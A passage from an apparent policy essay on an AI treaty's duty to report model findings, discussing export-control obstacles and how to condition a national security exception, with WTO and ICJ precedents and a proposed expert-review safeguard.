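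The disadvantage is that the Secretariat would depend on the developer's government. An administration that found a report embarrassing, or wanted to protect a leading company, could delay or withhold it. The treaty could reduce this risk by giving the agency a deadline and having the developer tell the Secretariat that a report exists, without disclosing controlled details.

Since GOV is part of the EAR, it doesn't authorize transfers of ITAR technical data. The State Department would need to separately authorize transfers of findings about militarized agents. Other countries would also have to change their rules, or a Dutch or Chinese developer could face the same problem when it reported to the Secretariat.

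### Would a security exception defeat the treaty?

Governments would almost certainly insist on a security exception. World trade law has one, which lets a country withhold information "the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests." The words "it considers" seem to leave the decision to the country withholding the information.

Critics could reasonably object that this would make the duty to publish voluntary. Nearly any important finding about an advanced model has some connection to security, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether a government withheld a finding because it would help an enemy or because it would embarrass an official or lower a company's share price.

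One possible reply is that an outside body can review the decision. Such a review can expose a weak excuse, but it can't make a powerful country comply. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel considered a nearby part of the same exception, which Russia had used to justify blocking Ukrainian goods in transit. Russia, supported by the United States, argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The panel disagreed, but found that Russia had met the conditions. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defense of its steel and aluminum tariffs, and the United States refused to remove them.

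A duty to give reasons is easier to enforce. Djibouti once asked France for the file of a criminal investigation, under a treaty that let either country refuse if it thought handing over the information would harm its essential interests, but required reasons for any refusal. In 2008 the International Court of Justice found that France had broken the treaty by failing to explain its refusal properly, even though the decision to refuse was largely France's own. The Court didn't order France to hand over the file.

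An AI treaty could set stricter conditions for a security exception. Only a government could use the exception, so a company couldn't cite security to protect its trade secrets. The government would have to identify the part it was withholding, give a reason within 30 days and publish the rest. The exception would expire after a year unless the government renewed it with new reasons. A small panel of experts whom both sides trusted could read the withheld part inside the country that held it, which would reduce the risk of a leak.

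A government that wanted to cheat could still give a vague reason or refuse to admit the panel. But other governments could count its refusals, see which subjects they concerned, and respond by sharing less themselves. This safeguard is modest, but better than an exception with no conditions. It is probably also better than a treaty with no exception, which the Senate would be unlikely to approve and which would encourage governments to hide findings instead of declaring that they had withheld them.

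These conditions would matter most for ordinary findings. In the Boston case, the United States could easily justify withholding the toxin step, but would struggle to explain why it also needed to withhold the table of scores.
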